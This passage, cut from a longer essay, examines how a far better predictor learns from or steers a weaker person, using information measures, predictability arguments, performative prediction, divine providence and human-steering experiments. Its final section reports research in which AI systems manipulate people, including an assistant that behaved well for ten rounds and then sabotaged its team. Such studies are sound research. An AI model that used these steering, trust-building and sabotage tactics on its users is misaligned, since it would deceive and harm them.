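For example, the client might choose her plans by the binary digits of pi. The rule fixes all her choices, so directed information is zero. But an adviser that hadn't spotted the rule would be wrong about half the time and learn one bit every morning. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about memory. An agent that can remember only five observations may find a deterministic environment unpredictable.

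Private knowledge has the opposite effect. Suppose the client tosses a coin at midnight to choose the next day's plan, and the adviser sees the result through a camera. Nobody could predict her choice from the record of past mornings, so the directed information from her words to the adviser's acts is one bit a day. But the adviser learns nothing when she speaks, because it already knows her choice. In Abel and colleagues' model, an agent can act only on the history of the exchange, so the camera's pictures would also have to count as observations, and the adviser would receive the bit at midnight instead of in the morning.

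A far better modeller is likely to have a lot of private knowledge. Measurements based only on its conversation with a person may therefore greatly overstate how much it learns from that person's words.

### Changing the word to see what happens

The adviser might act on what it saw through the camera at midnight and ignore what she says in the morning. Her words would still match its acts perfectly, and the directed information would still be one bit a day, but her words would have no effect on what it does.

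The way to find out is to change what she says and see whether the adviser's act changes too. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, built a measure on this idea, and published it in a journal in 2008. They called it information flow. In its simplest form, with x for her word and y for the adviser's act, it is:

Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y | x̂) × log₂ [ p(y | x̂) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(y | x̂′) ]

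The hat on x̂ means that an experimenter has set her word to x instead of waiting for her to say it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that removing the hats gives ordinary mutual information.

The information flow from the client's words is zero for the adviser that acts on the camera, because changing her words would not change what the adviser does. For the client who alternates between plans, the flow is one bit a morning, because she names each plan half the time and setting her word to either one would determine what the adviser did. Directed information gives the reverse result in each case.

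The flow can still be zero when there is causal dependence, because the formula weights each word by how often the speaker says it. If the regular customer always orders coffee, the information flow from her to the waiter is zero, even though he would bring tea if she asked. To detect this dependence, the experimenter has to give tea some weight. For instance, if the experimenter chooses her order at random, with even odds of coffee or tea, the flow is one bit.

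*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) compares the two kinds of measure in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule studied in the paper, most of the row settles into a repeating background pattern, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it.

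Lizier and Prokopenko measured information transfer with transfer entropy, which is how much one cell's value improves a prediction of another cell's next value when the second cell's past is already known. In the background, transfer entropy was close to zero, because each cell's past was almost enough to predict its future. But information flow was about as strong in the background as in the gliders, because changing a cell's value there would have changed its neighbour's. Averaged over the whole run, transfer entropy from each cell to the one on its right was 0.08 bits and information flow was 0.52 bits. Lizier and Prokopenko concluded that both results were correct answers to different questions.

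A predictable person is in the same position as a background cell. The adviser could have worked out everything she tells it, but its actions still depend on what she says.

She may be unable to confirm this, though. If she has always alternated, the record doesn't show what the adviser would do on a morning when she broke the pattern. Lizier and Prokopenko had a similar difficulty when they tested for influence from cells further away. The automaton never produced all the combinations they needed, so they had to rely on knowing its rule.

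A client who doesn't know whether her adviser waits for her word or acts on its forecast could test it by choosing something out of character. This would work with an imperfect predictor, but a perfect one would have foreseen the choice and could carry it out without listening to her. If she sees only the results, she cannot tell which kind of adviser she has.

### Problems with both kinds of measure

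*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) showed that transfer entropy can miss influence and can also overstate one party's share of it. Both of the paper's examples are easy to restate in terms of advice.

Suppose a husband and wife each toss a coin every morning to name plan A or plan B, and the adviser buys shares if they agree and bonds if they disagree. Knowing only one spouse's choice doesn't help predict what the adviser will buy, so the transfer entropy from each spouse to the adviser is zero. Yet either spouse could change what it buys by naming the other plan.

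Suppose a client tosses a coin to decide whether to tell her adviser to "switch" from yesterday's plan or "stay" with it, and the adviser follows her instruction. The transfer entropy from her to the adviser is one bit. But her word doesn't reveal which plan the adviser will follow unless one also knows yesterday's plan. James and colleagues argue that the bit comes from her word and yesterday's plan together, so it is wrong to credit it to her alone.

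Directed information is essentially a sum of transfer entropies, so it has the same faults. James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure has them too. The couple's example supports this, because the measured flow from the wife depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If the experimenter changes only her word while the husband keeps tossing his coin, shares and bonds stay equally likely, so the flow from her is zero. If the experimenter also fixes the husband's word, the flow is one bit. When many people speak to the same stronger party, there may be no single correct figure for how much each of them influences it.

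*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises a different objection to measures based on intervention. Intervening disturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the undisturbed system. This is a serious worry with a very good predictor. If an adviser is certain that its client will say "plan A" and an experimenter makes her say "plan B", the adviser may suspect that someone is threatening her and refuse to act. The experiment would then show how the adviser responds when it suspects something is wrong, but not whether it normally depends on her word.

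### Which measure captures being affected

A patient who knows exactly how much the dentist's drill will hurt is still hurt by it. Being affected by something is therefore different from being informed by it. Measures based on intervention come closer to capturing the effect, because they test for causal dependence whether or not the superior intelligence predicted what would happen.

Information flow can overstate a person's contribution. Suppose the adviser tosses a coin to decide which of two plans to recommend, the person asks for that plan, and the adviser carries it out. Changing her request would change what the adviser does, so the information flow from her request is one bit. But she only repeated the adviser's recommendation. The directed information from her is zero, which correctly shows that she added nothing.

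Describing her position takes both figures. Information flow measures whether her word makes a difference, and directed information measures whether it contains anything that the exchange so far had not already settled. A client who alternates between plans for her own reasons and one who repeats what the adviser recommends both have an information flow of one bit and directed information of zero. To tell them apart, one would have to know where the pattern came from.

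### Receiving an experience without learning from it

The example of the dentist's patient also raises the question of whether an experience can matter to someone who learns nothing from it. Process theologians have reason to think it can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that God's knowledge of people is closer to what Bertrand Russell called knowledge by acquaintance than to knowledge by description. A historian knows Napoleon by description, through facts about him, while someone who feels a pain knows it by acquaintance, through direct contact with the pain itself.

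The philosopher Anthony Kenny wrote in 1979 that the traditional account of omniscience gives God "the informational content of our perceptions without the hedonistic content". This God would know that a woman was grieving, and how badly, but feel nothing. Process theologians think that perfect knowledge of her grief has to include feeling it with her.

People often value being heard by someone who learns nothing from it. A widow may tell her sister about a funeral they both attended. The sister already knows what happened and can probably guess what the widow will say next, but she still receives something by listening. The widow would notice the difference if her sister left the room.

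The sister may learn something the first time she listens, such as what the widow's grief feels like that day, and someone who thinks only information matters could say that this is why her listening matters. But if the widow felt exactly the same the next evening and used the same words, her sister would learn nothing new, and most people would still think it mattered whether she listened.

A perfect predictor might foresee a person's grief by simulating it in full. If it feels what it simulates, it may already have felt something just like her grief before she does. Hartshorne's view depends on an open future, so it does not carry over to a being that can foresee everything. Anyone applying it to such a being would need to argue that feeling her actual grief is different from feeling a perfect copy in advance. The fact that the grief is hers might be enough of a difference, much as parents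 who have watched the rehearsal still want to be at the performance.

Even then, sharing her grief would not give her influence over what the predictor does. She also could not tell from its behaviour whether it felt anything, since a predictor that felt nothing could still say whatever a sympathetic listener would.

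## How far a person can be predicted

The better a predictor is, the less it learns from the people it predicts, but its accuracy may have a limit. Someone who hears a prediction about herself can try to make it false. Around 1960, several writers used this fact to argue that nobody could fully predict human choices. Their arguments apply even if every event has a physical cause, so they don't rely on the process theologians' belief in an open future.

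### Porridge or prunes

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay imagined someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. A "super-observer" knows the complete state of her brain and calculates that she will choose porridge. He writes this down and hands her the note. But reading the note changes her brain, so it is no longer in the state he used for his calculation. She can now choose porridge as he predicted, or choose prunes to prove him wrong.

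The observer could try to allow for the effect of the note. But the new note would have a different effect, which he would have to allow for too. MacKay thought this would go on for ever.

He did not think all human behaviour was like this. Telling someone that she is about to sneeze won't help her stop. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he added the example of breathing. Reading a description of how fast she is breathing may excite a person and make her breathe faster, but a scientist who knows how strong this effect is can write a description that becomes correct once the person has read it.

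MacKay accepted that an observer might correctly predict her breakfast if he didn't tell her the prediction. He claimed only that there is no prediction of her choice that she would be both right to believe and wrong to disbelieve. The philosopher John Thorp objected that a computer could adjust its predictions to allow for how she would react, and that she would sometimes be right to believe them. Christopher Tinker, who defends MacKay in *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy*, replies that she still would not be wrong to disbelieve them, because her disbelief would make them false.

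Tinker's reply works for a complete description of a person's brain, since believing and disbelieving the description are different brain states. It works less well for a prediction about breakfast. A woman who has eaten porridge every day for twenty years might read a note predicting porridge, doubt it, and eat porridge anyway. If the options are porridge and prunes, a person can respond to such a note in four ways: eat porridge regardless, eat prunes regardless, eat what the note predicts, or eat the other. Only a person who eats the other makes every possible note wrong.

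### Scriven's argument and the reply to it

The philosopher Michael Scriven wanted to show that some choices are unpredictable even in secret. His argument, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), concerns a chooser who can work out the prediction without being told. It has three conditions:

- She chooses rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.
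- She cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets.
- She knows everything the predictor knows about her, and can work out what it implies before she has to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information implied that a person would choose plan A. She would work this out and choose plan B, so the prediction would be false. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain a mistake or imply no prediction. Keeping the prediction secret would not help, because the information would not imply a correct one.

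In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson point out that Scriven's argument rests on a hidden assumption, that the predictor and the person trying to defy it can both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out the result of her calculations to predict her, and she has to repeat its calculations to defy it, so the more either one calculates, the more the other has to.

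It may be impossible for a predictor and a person trying to defy its predictions to both have enough computing power. Suppose the predictor needs at least twice as many steps as she can carry out, and she needs at least as many as the predictor can carry out. No pair of numbers meets both requirements. If she can carry out a million steps, a predictor with two million will finish and she will not. If she buys a faster computer and can carry out two million, she can defy that predictor but not one with four million.

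Lewis and Richardson concluded that for any chooser there could be a predictor able to predict her, and for any predictor there could be a chooser able to avoid being predicted by it. Scriven's argument required a single chooser who could escape every predictor. Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser with no limit on her calculations, but the predictor could then be unlimited too, and neither might ever finish calculating.

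Their reply matters a great deal when one party models the other far better. The weaker party cannot repeat the stronger party's calculations, so she fails Scriven's third condition. She can still defy a prediction, but only if the stronger party reveals it to her, because then she doesn't have to calculate it herself. Even a revealed prediction may come true if she has no wish to resist it.

Predictions can be hard to keep secret from the people they concern. Scriven gave the example of an insurer that refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The refusal shows her that the insurer expects her to crash, and she may then drive more carefully. Scriven advised predictors with secret knowledge about someone not to use it until they had a great deal to gain, since using it could reveal it.

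Scriven applied the same reasoning to God, arguing that God can know what people will do only by hiding that knowledge from them or by taking away their capacity to defy it. He thought this limited God's power or benevolence to some degree. A machine that predicts people would face a similar restriction, but it might lose very little by keeping its predictions secret.

Defiance can also make a person easier to steer. Suppose a client always does the opposite of what her adviser says she will do. If the adviser wants her to choose plan B, it can announce that she will choose plan A and write "plan B" in a sealed envelope. She then proves the announcement wrong by choosing plan B, which is what the adviser predicted and wanted.

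This trick works less well when she has more options. If there are 100 plans, an adviser who knows that she will avoid the named plan still has 99 possibilities left. She could also choose at random, which Scriven recommended to people who don't know what the predictor expects. With 100 equally likely plans, the adviser would then have a 1% chance of guessing correctly. But she would have to give up choosing the plan she thought best.

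### Announced predictions that come true

Public forecasts pose a similar problem for groups, since an election forecast can change how people vote. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that forecasters can sometimes allow for the effect of their own forecast. The social scientist Herbert Simon showed the same in a separate paper that year.

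*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises an earlier result about forecasts that affect what they predict. Let P be the value the forecaster announces and R(P) the value that then occurs. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. At least one correct forecast exists if R is bounded (its values stay within fixed limits) and continuous (small changes in the forecast never make the result jump).

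Suppose a town is voting on a new road. Its supporters are less likely to vote if they expect to win, so announcing that a share x will vote for the road makes the actual share 0.8 − 0.5x. If the pollster announces 80%, the road gets 40%. If she announces 40% instead, it gets 60%. Announcing 60% would produce 50%, and announcing 50% would produce 55%. The correct forecast satisfies:

x = 0.8 − 0.5x, so 1.5x = 0.8 and x ≈ 0.53

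If the pollster announces about 53%, about 53% vote for the road. In this case the corrections do go on forever, as MacKay thought, but each is half the size of the one before, so they converge on the right answer.

If the pollster announces 0%, the actual share cannot be lower than her forecast, and if she announces 100%, it cannot be higher. If the actual share changes without jumping as her forecast rises from 0% to 100%, at least one forecast must equal the share that results from it.

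Scriven objected that real voters may not respond so smoothly. Suppose 55% of voters back a candidate, but some of them want to show support without him winning. If the pollster publishes a forecast above 50%, these voters switch and he gets 45%. If she publishes a forecast of 50% or less, they stay with him and he gets 55%. No published forecast is correct, because the result drops from 55% to 45% when the forecast passes 50%, without ever matching it.

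Telling a person what she is predicted to do can change what she does. In an extreme case, a defiant person choosing between porridge and prunes reads a note predicting her choice and always picks the other food. There is no option between the two that the note could predict instead, so any prediction she reads will be wrong.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo proved that forecasters can get around such jumps by choosing their forecasts partly at random. Suppose Scriven's election is repeated many times, and each time the pollster tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 50% or 50.1%. The candidate gets 55% after the first announcement and 45% after the second, so the results average 50%, which is about what the pollster forecast. The forecasts are calibrated, which roughly means that they are right on average,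 but each one is wrong by about five points. Perdomo also proved that forecasts can be calibrated and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

To make an accurate public forecast, a forecaster has to know how people will respond to it, including how far they will believe it. Palacio-Vera points out that human forecasters may never know this. A vastly superior intelligence might, so the main practical obstacle to accurate public forecasts could be much smaller for it.

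Palacio-Vera also shows that it matters how people respond to what they expect others to do. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and savers in a bank run are trackers. When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction can exist even if a correct private one does not. A trusted forecaster might be right whether it announced that everyone would withdraw their money or that nobody would, so its choice of prediction would determine what happened to the bank.

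### Learning what people will do, or changing it

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for what they called performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if a school predicts that a pupil will fail, it may respond by giving her extra lessons, and she may then pass.

"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two standards for a predictor whose use changes the people it predicts. The predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor would have a lower error on the data produced by its use. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible error when each predictor is judged on the data that its own use would produce. A stable predictor may not be optimal, because a different one might have made people easier to predict.

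Suppose an app tells its users how likely they are to choose plan A over plan B, and they follow the forecast exactly. If it announces 50%, each user chooses plan A with 50% probability. If it announces 100%, they all choose plan A. Both forecasts are correct. But if the app counts plan A as 1 and plan B as 0, and measures its error on each user as the squared difference between the forecast and her choice, the average error is 0.25 for the first forecast and zero for the second. The second forecast is more accurate because it makes everyone choose the same plan.

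A predictor can become accurate by learning what people will do or by moving them towards what it predicted. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a well-known case from finance. The Black–Scholes–Merton model gives a price for options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo found that traders' use of the model helped make it true.

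Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) measured how far a firm can steer people's behaviour by its "performative power", the largest average change in behaviour it could cause by changing its algorithm. If the most influential change available to a video app would alter its users' viewing by an average of 12 minutes a day, its performative power over viewing time is 12 minutes a day. A firm with little performative power can do no better than learn from the behaviour it already sees, while one with a lot may do better by steering people.

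An app that correctly predicted its users' choices 70% of the time last year and 95% of the time this year may have learned their tastes, or it may have narrowed them. The rise in accuracy alone does not show which happened. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as an intervention that can change what the person does. To test for this effect, the app could make predictions about all its users but, for a random half, neither show the predictions nor act on them. If it were much less accurate for that half, some of its accuracy for the other half would come from its influence. Influence from earlier years could still affect both halves, though.

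### Predicting averages and predicting one person

Research on how well AI systems predict people often mixes predicting groups with predicting individuals. A forecaster who knows that 60% of people in an office prefer coffee to tea can predict the total number of coffees very well. But if she knows nothing else, her best guess for each person is coffee, and she will be wrong 40% of the time.

In 2024, Park and colleagues ran an early large test of predicting particular people. They interviewed just over 1,000 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported a score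 of 85%. The interviews helped, since models given only people's demographic details scored about 71% on this scale.

Results from 2025 were less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", which are language models that answer as particular people using detailed information about them. The twins had to answer questions unlike those used to build them. Their accuracy was as follows:

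| What the prediction used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed personal data | 0.748 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 |
| Random guesses | 0.629 |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The scores can also mislead, as the random guesses show, because accuracy here measures how close a prediction is to the person's answer, and a wrong prediction can still be close. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecaster who always guessed 0.5 would score 0.75 without knowing anything about them.

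The detailed data helped the twins predict how people differed from one another, but the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's. Park and colleagues may have had better results because long interviews reveal more, or because their survey questions were closer to what people had talked about.

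*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. The researchers gave language models text that people had written, and compared the models' predictions with what one would guess about people in general. Many models stayed close to the general guess. Such a guess is rarely far wrong, so a low average error did not show that a model had recognised anything individual. GPT-4 showed the most convincing signs of individual prediction, but only for some traits. GPT-4 was released in 2023, so its results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

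The Centaur model, which Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. To predict a choice, Centaur uses the instructions and the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. It predicted choices better than psychologists' models in nearly every experiment, and could also predict choices in tasks that the researchers had altered.

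Centaur's critics mostly question whether it explains the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system could give the same answers as people without thinking, so matching their answers doesn't show that Centaur works the way people do.

These are good objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but they matter less for prediction. Sailors used tables to predict the tides long before Newton explained them. The lack of a mechanism could still be a problem in unfamiliar situations, where past behaviour is a poor guide. Centaur's success is also in short experiments with a few options, which is very different from predicting what someone will say to her sister next week.

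### Predictors far better than today's

The tests of digital twins don't show that people are inherently hard to predict. The twins were based on survey answers, while a stronger party might have years of a person's messages and purchases and a record of how she reacted to each piece of advice. It might also make better use of the same survey answers. But the tests also don't show that better data and more intelligence would make her almost fully predictable.

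A predictor might be able to exceed the 81% figure from Park and colleagues, which is sometimes treated as a ceiling because it seems unfair to expect a model to predict someone better than she can repeat herself. A person may change her answer for reasons that a better observer could see, such as a bad night's sleep or a story in the news. A predictor could do much better than 81% if most changes have causes like these, but not if many of them are more like coin tosses. Nobody knows how much of the inconsistency is of each kind.

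The people in these studies also never saw the predictions about them, so the results cannot show how often people would defy a system that told them what they were about to do.

A stronger party that controls the options might not need to predict difficult choices. A shop that stocks only one brand of coffee can predict which brand its customers will buy there without knowing much about them.

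## How a stronger party can answer every move and still settle the outcome

A stronger party can be sure of getting its way without predicting what people will do. A good chess player beats a beginner without knowing which moves the beginner will make, because she can answer any of them. Philosophers have used this example to explain how God could guarantee the outcome of history while leaving people free. It also shows how someone could surprise a stronger party at every step, and get a different response each time, without changing the outcome.

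### The chess master

In *The Dilemma of Determinism* (1884), a lecture defending the idea that some events really could go either way, the philosopher William James imagined a chess expert playing a novice. The expert can't foresee the novice's next move, but he knows every possible move and how to meet it. However the game goes, the expert wins. James compared the novice to people and the expert to God, who would not know every detail of history until it happened but could still be certain of how it would turn out.

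The British philosopher Peter Geach developed a similar picture in the 1970s, and the blog post *God in Check* (2011) quotes two versions of it. In one, a chess master plays twenty opponents at once without looking at the boards or needing to stop and think. In the other, from Geach's book *Providence and Evil* (1977), God can even announce his plan beforehand, as a master might name the square where he will promote a pawn and give checkmate. God carries out the plan through both the people who help it and those who try to hinder it.

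This kind of announcement is much harder to defy than the ones in MacKay's and Scriven's arguments. A woman who reads a prediction that she will choose porridge can choose prunes instead. But Geach's master announces only the result and leaves his opponent free to choose her moves, so nothing she does at the board will prove him wrong.

### A game with 27 courses and one result

A game much simpler than chess can show exactly how this works. Two players start with 12 counters and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last counter wins. The novice goes first, and whenever she takes k counters, the master takes 4 − k.

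Each pair of moves therefore removes four counters, leaving eight, then four, then none. The master always takes the last counter. The novice chooses three times, with three options each time, so the game can go in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, and the master wins all of them.

If she picks each number at random, her moves carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits of information. His replies depend entirely on her moves, which don't depend on his. Measured by directed information, all the influence runs from her to him, but she can't change who wins. The adviser that topped up every transfer to £40 a day used the same strategy.

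A player can answer every move and win without understanding the opponent. In a game where two players take turns removing one to three counters from a pile of 12, and whoever takes the last counter wins, a child who goes second can beat a chess champion. The child subtracts the number the champion took from four and takes that many. Learning this rule wouldn't help the champion, because the first player has no winning move with 12 counters. With 13, she could take one and use the rule herself. Whoever chose the number of counters and the order of play settled the result before the game began. A superior intelligence would presumably be good at finding positions like this and putting people in them.

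The novice still controls how many counters she finishes with, from three to nine. If each counter is worth £10, she goes home with between £30 and £90, and she may care more about that than about who took the last one.

The master's guarantee also depends on being able to offset every move the novice might make. Suppose she alone may take up to four counters. She takes four, which he cannot offset, and leaves him eight. She can then answer his moves with the rule, and she wins.

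People do many things that nobody can undo, so a plan is easier to guarantee when it specifies less. If a careless driver kills a pedestrian, a planner who wanted the pedestrian to live has failed, but one who only wanted the town to prosper in a hundred years can probably work around the death. A plan that specifies less also leaves more for other people to decide.

### Disagreements about the chess picture

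*God in Check* discusses the philosopher Richard Creel, who used the picture to argue that people never affect God's will. God can decide in advance how to respond to each thing a person might do, so God never has a reason to wait before deciding. In the counting game, the master could write his three replies on a card before sitting down. The novice's move would determine which reply he used, but it would not change what he had written.

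*God in Check* objects that a God who knew only the possible moves might choose badly and lose, because the right reply may depend on the opponent's strategy. That is wrong about the counting game, where replying with 4 − k beats every strategy. The objection does hold for positions with no guaranteed win, and the opening position in chess may be one of them, since nobody knows whether perfect play leads to a win or a draw.

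Followers of Aquinas reject the chess picture for a different reason. They think it gives people too much independence, even though God always wins. Dominican House of Studies' *God the Chess Master?* denies that there is any "give and take" between God's action and people's. Aquinas thought that God causes people's free decisions, so in his view God does not wait for people to move before acting.

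The counting game also exposes a gap in the process theologians' case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they take power over others to mean power over beings that have some power of their own. The master has this kind of power over the novice, since he wins without determining any of the novice's moves. Some self-determination at every step is therefore not enough to give people influence on the outcome.

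Process theologians can answer that their God has less control than the chess master, who moves his own pieces. Their God acts only by offering possibilities to creatures. This God cannot guarantee the outcome, because a creature may refuse the act that was meant to offset what another creature did.

### Middle knowledge

Because of its objection, *God in Check* recommends middle knowledge, which would let God win even from a position with no guaranteed win. Suppose the master has to go first with 12 counters. The novice would beat him if she knew the rule, but she doesn't. The master knows that if he takes one counter, she will correctly take three, but if he takes two, she will mistakenly take one. So he takes two, she takes one, and he takes one. That leaves eight counters with her to move, and he can't lose.

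The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina based a theory of providence on this kind of knowledge in 1588. Traditional theists believe that God guides everything that happens and never learns anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* explains. Molina wanted to combine this with a strong form of human freedom, on which a person who chooses one thing could have chosen another in exactly the same circumstances. He divided God's knowledge into three stages, which follow one another in order of explanation and not in time:

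1. Natural knowledge is knowledge of everything that could possibly happen.
2. Middle knowledge is knowledge of what free creatures would choose, including creatures that God never creates.
3. Free knowledge is knowledge of what will actually happen. God has it because God has decided which creatures to create and which situations to put them in.

Molina's followers often cite a story from the First Book of Samuel. David is hiding from King Saul in the town of Keilah, and asks God whether Saul will come there and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God says yes to both. David leaves, so neither happens. God seems to have known what people would have done in a situation that never arose.

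Knowing this much about people gives God a great deal of control without forcing anybody. Suppose an adviser wants its client to choose plan B. It knows that she would choose plan A on most mornings but plan B on the day after payday, so it asks her then. The more situations it can choose from, the more likely it is to find one that suits it. If there is a 10% chance that she would choose plan B in any given situation, and the situations are independent, the adviser has a 65% chance of finding a suitable one among 10 and a 99.997% chance among 100.

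Critics object that this is manipulation. The philosopher William Hasker compared Molina's God to someone who knows which buttons to press. A fraudster who waits until a widow is lonely before asking her for money doesn't force her to hand it over either, but most people would still say he manipulated her.

Molinists reply that God arranges the situation but not the choice. The client could still choose plan A on the day after payday, and if she had been going to choose it, God would have known that instead. They add that people often use this kind of knowledge kindly. A mother who knows that her son is bad-tempered in the evening may wait until breakfast to ask about his exams. On this view, the fraudster does wrong because he wants to harm the widow and hides it from her.

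The reply defends God's motives fairly well, but the mother and the fraudster have the same kind of control over when the question comes up. As with the father in Loomer's example, who wanted his daughter to study law, kindness doesn't make a relation more mutual.

The limits on what God can arrange give Molinists a better argument for mutual influence. If the client would choose plan A in every situation, no adviser could get her to choose plan B freely, however much the adviser knew. Molina thought that God does not decide what people would choose and has to work with whatever those choices would be. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used this idea in 1974 to argue that God may have been unable to create free people who never do wrong.

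God's plan therefore depends on what people would do, but this is a strange kind of influence, because people who never exist have it just as much. If God decided not to create a certain woman because she would have started a war, then facts about what she would have chosen changed history, though she never chose anything. At this stage God is responding to facts about possible people, and no actual person has yet done anything to affect the plan.

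### Could the choice have gone otherwise?

Process theologians object that a choice God knows in this way could not have gone otherwise. Before the client existed, it was already true that she would choose plan B on the day after payday, and God acted on that truth by putting her in that situation. When the day comes, she can do nothing to make it false.

In this form, the objection moves too quickly from what she *would* do to what she *must* do. The waiter was certain that his regular customer would order coffee, but his certainty did not prevent her from ordering tea. A Molinist can say the same about God, whose certainty is greater but has no more effect on the choice.

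A harder form of the objection is the question of what made the truth about her true. Her choice can't have made it true if she never faces that choice, as the people of Keilah never did. If God made it true, God decided for her. Hartshorne's view of time leaves no third possibility. Aquinas had compared God to a man in a high tower who sees a whole caravan of travellers at once, and Hartshorne replied that there is no fixed set of travellers to see, because new ones keep joining. Middle knowledge would require God to see every traveller who might have joined, and where each would have gone. Some Molinists answer that such truths don't need anything to make them true. If so, God takes account of facts that hold for no reason, and it is hard to see why these should count as anyone's contribution.

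A human or artificial adviser doesn't raise this puzzle, because it learns what its client would do by studying her and people like her, so its knowledge comes partly from choices she has made. But that knowledge is incomplete, and if her choices are open in Molina's sense, the adviser could only ever learn how likely she is to make them.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

A program that predicts how someone would react to each thing one might do next has a crude, fallible version of middle knowledge. In an early experiment, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used such a program to steer people. They did it in three steps:

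1. They trained a neural network on records of people doing a task in the normal way, until it could predict what a person would do next.
2. They trained a second program by letting it practise on the first. It received a reward whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted.
3. They used the second program on new people.

Training on real people would have taken far too long, so the second program did all its practising on the simulation. The researchers tried this on three tasks:

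| Task | What the program controlled | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, again and again | Which square would pay out on each turn | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Press a key for one shape but not for another | The order of the shapes | 139 | People made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner for ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | 209 and 155 | The program earned more, or shared earnings more evenly, depending on its goal |

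In the first task, the program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't steer people by rewarding the target more often. It placed the target's rewards where people were likely to find them. Once someone had settled on the target, it assigned the other square's rewards to turns when that person was unlikely to choose it. The 70% is the share of all choices that went to the target, not the share of people the program succeeded with. Without steering, one would expect about 50%.

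The program needed a model of the right kind of chooser. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version on a simple learning algorithm instead of human data. In simulations, each version produced a bias of more than 70% against the kind of chooser it had been trained on. When each was paired with the other kind, the figures fell to 55% and 58%.

The second task is the most one-sided of the three because the program received no information about the participant's responses. It set the order of the shapes using only what it had learned from earlier participants and the number of turns so far. It therefore had no plasticity, in the earlier section's sense, towards the current participant, but it still changed her behavior slightly, adding about two errors in 350 turns.

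In the investment task, each person had 20 units a round and could send any number of them to the program. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the program decided how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to build trust, then repaid less and less, and returned nothing in the last round. When its goal was to even out the earnings, it also built trust early on, but used that trust to reach a fair result. The effect of this technique on people therefore depended on a goal they had no part in setting.

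### Later experiments

The two-squares task became an international competition in which researchers designed ways to bias people's choices and the organisers tested these methods on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry that used no learned model, only a hand-written rule based on the idea that people like regularity. Rewards for the target square arrived in a pattern as long as the person kept choosing it, and the pattern broke down if she tried the other one. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as in the 2020 experiment. The steering also cost them money, since those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average and the others found 24.6.

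Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that their rule beat every other entry. But *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by the competition's organisers Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, concluded that mathematical models of choice worked best. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule came from a model that combines several known habits of choosing. The two claims may be about different tracks of the competition, since one was for schedules fixed in advance and the other for schedules that reacted to each choice. Either way, the hand-written rule suggests that steering people this much in a simple task doesn't require a detailed model of them.

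A learned model seems to have mattered more in *Learning to Lie* (2025), which tested teams of people with an AI assistant. The assistant behaved well for 10 rounds, then tried to lower the team's score for the next 15. An assistant with a learned model of the team succeeded against 13 teams. One with a hand-built model did worse against another 12, and its effect was not statistically significant. The samples were small, but the difference between the two assistants was significant.

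Some people are harder to steer than others. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) classed 36% of its participants as resistant. Participants' choices before the steering began also predicted how susceptible they were (r = −0.60). The resistance is reassuring, but a stronger party could use the same measurements to find people who are easier to steer.

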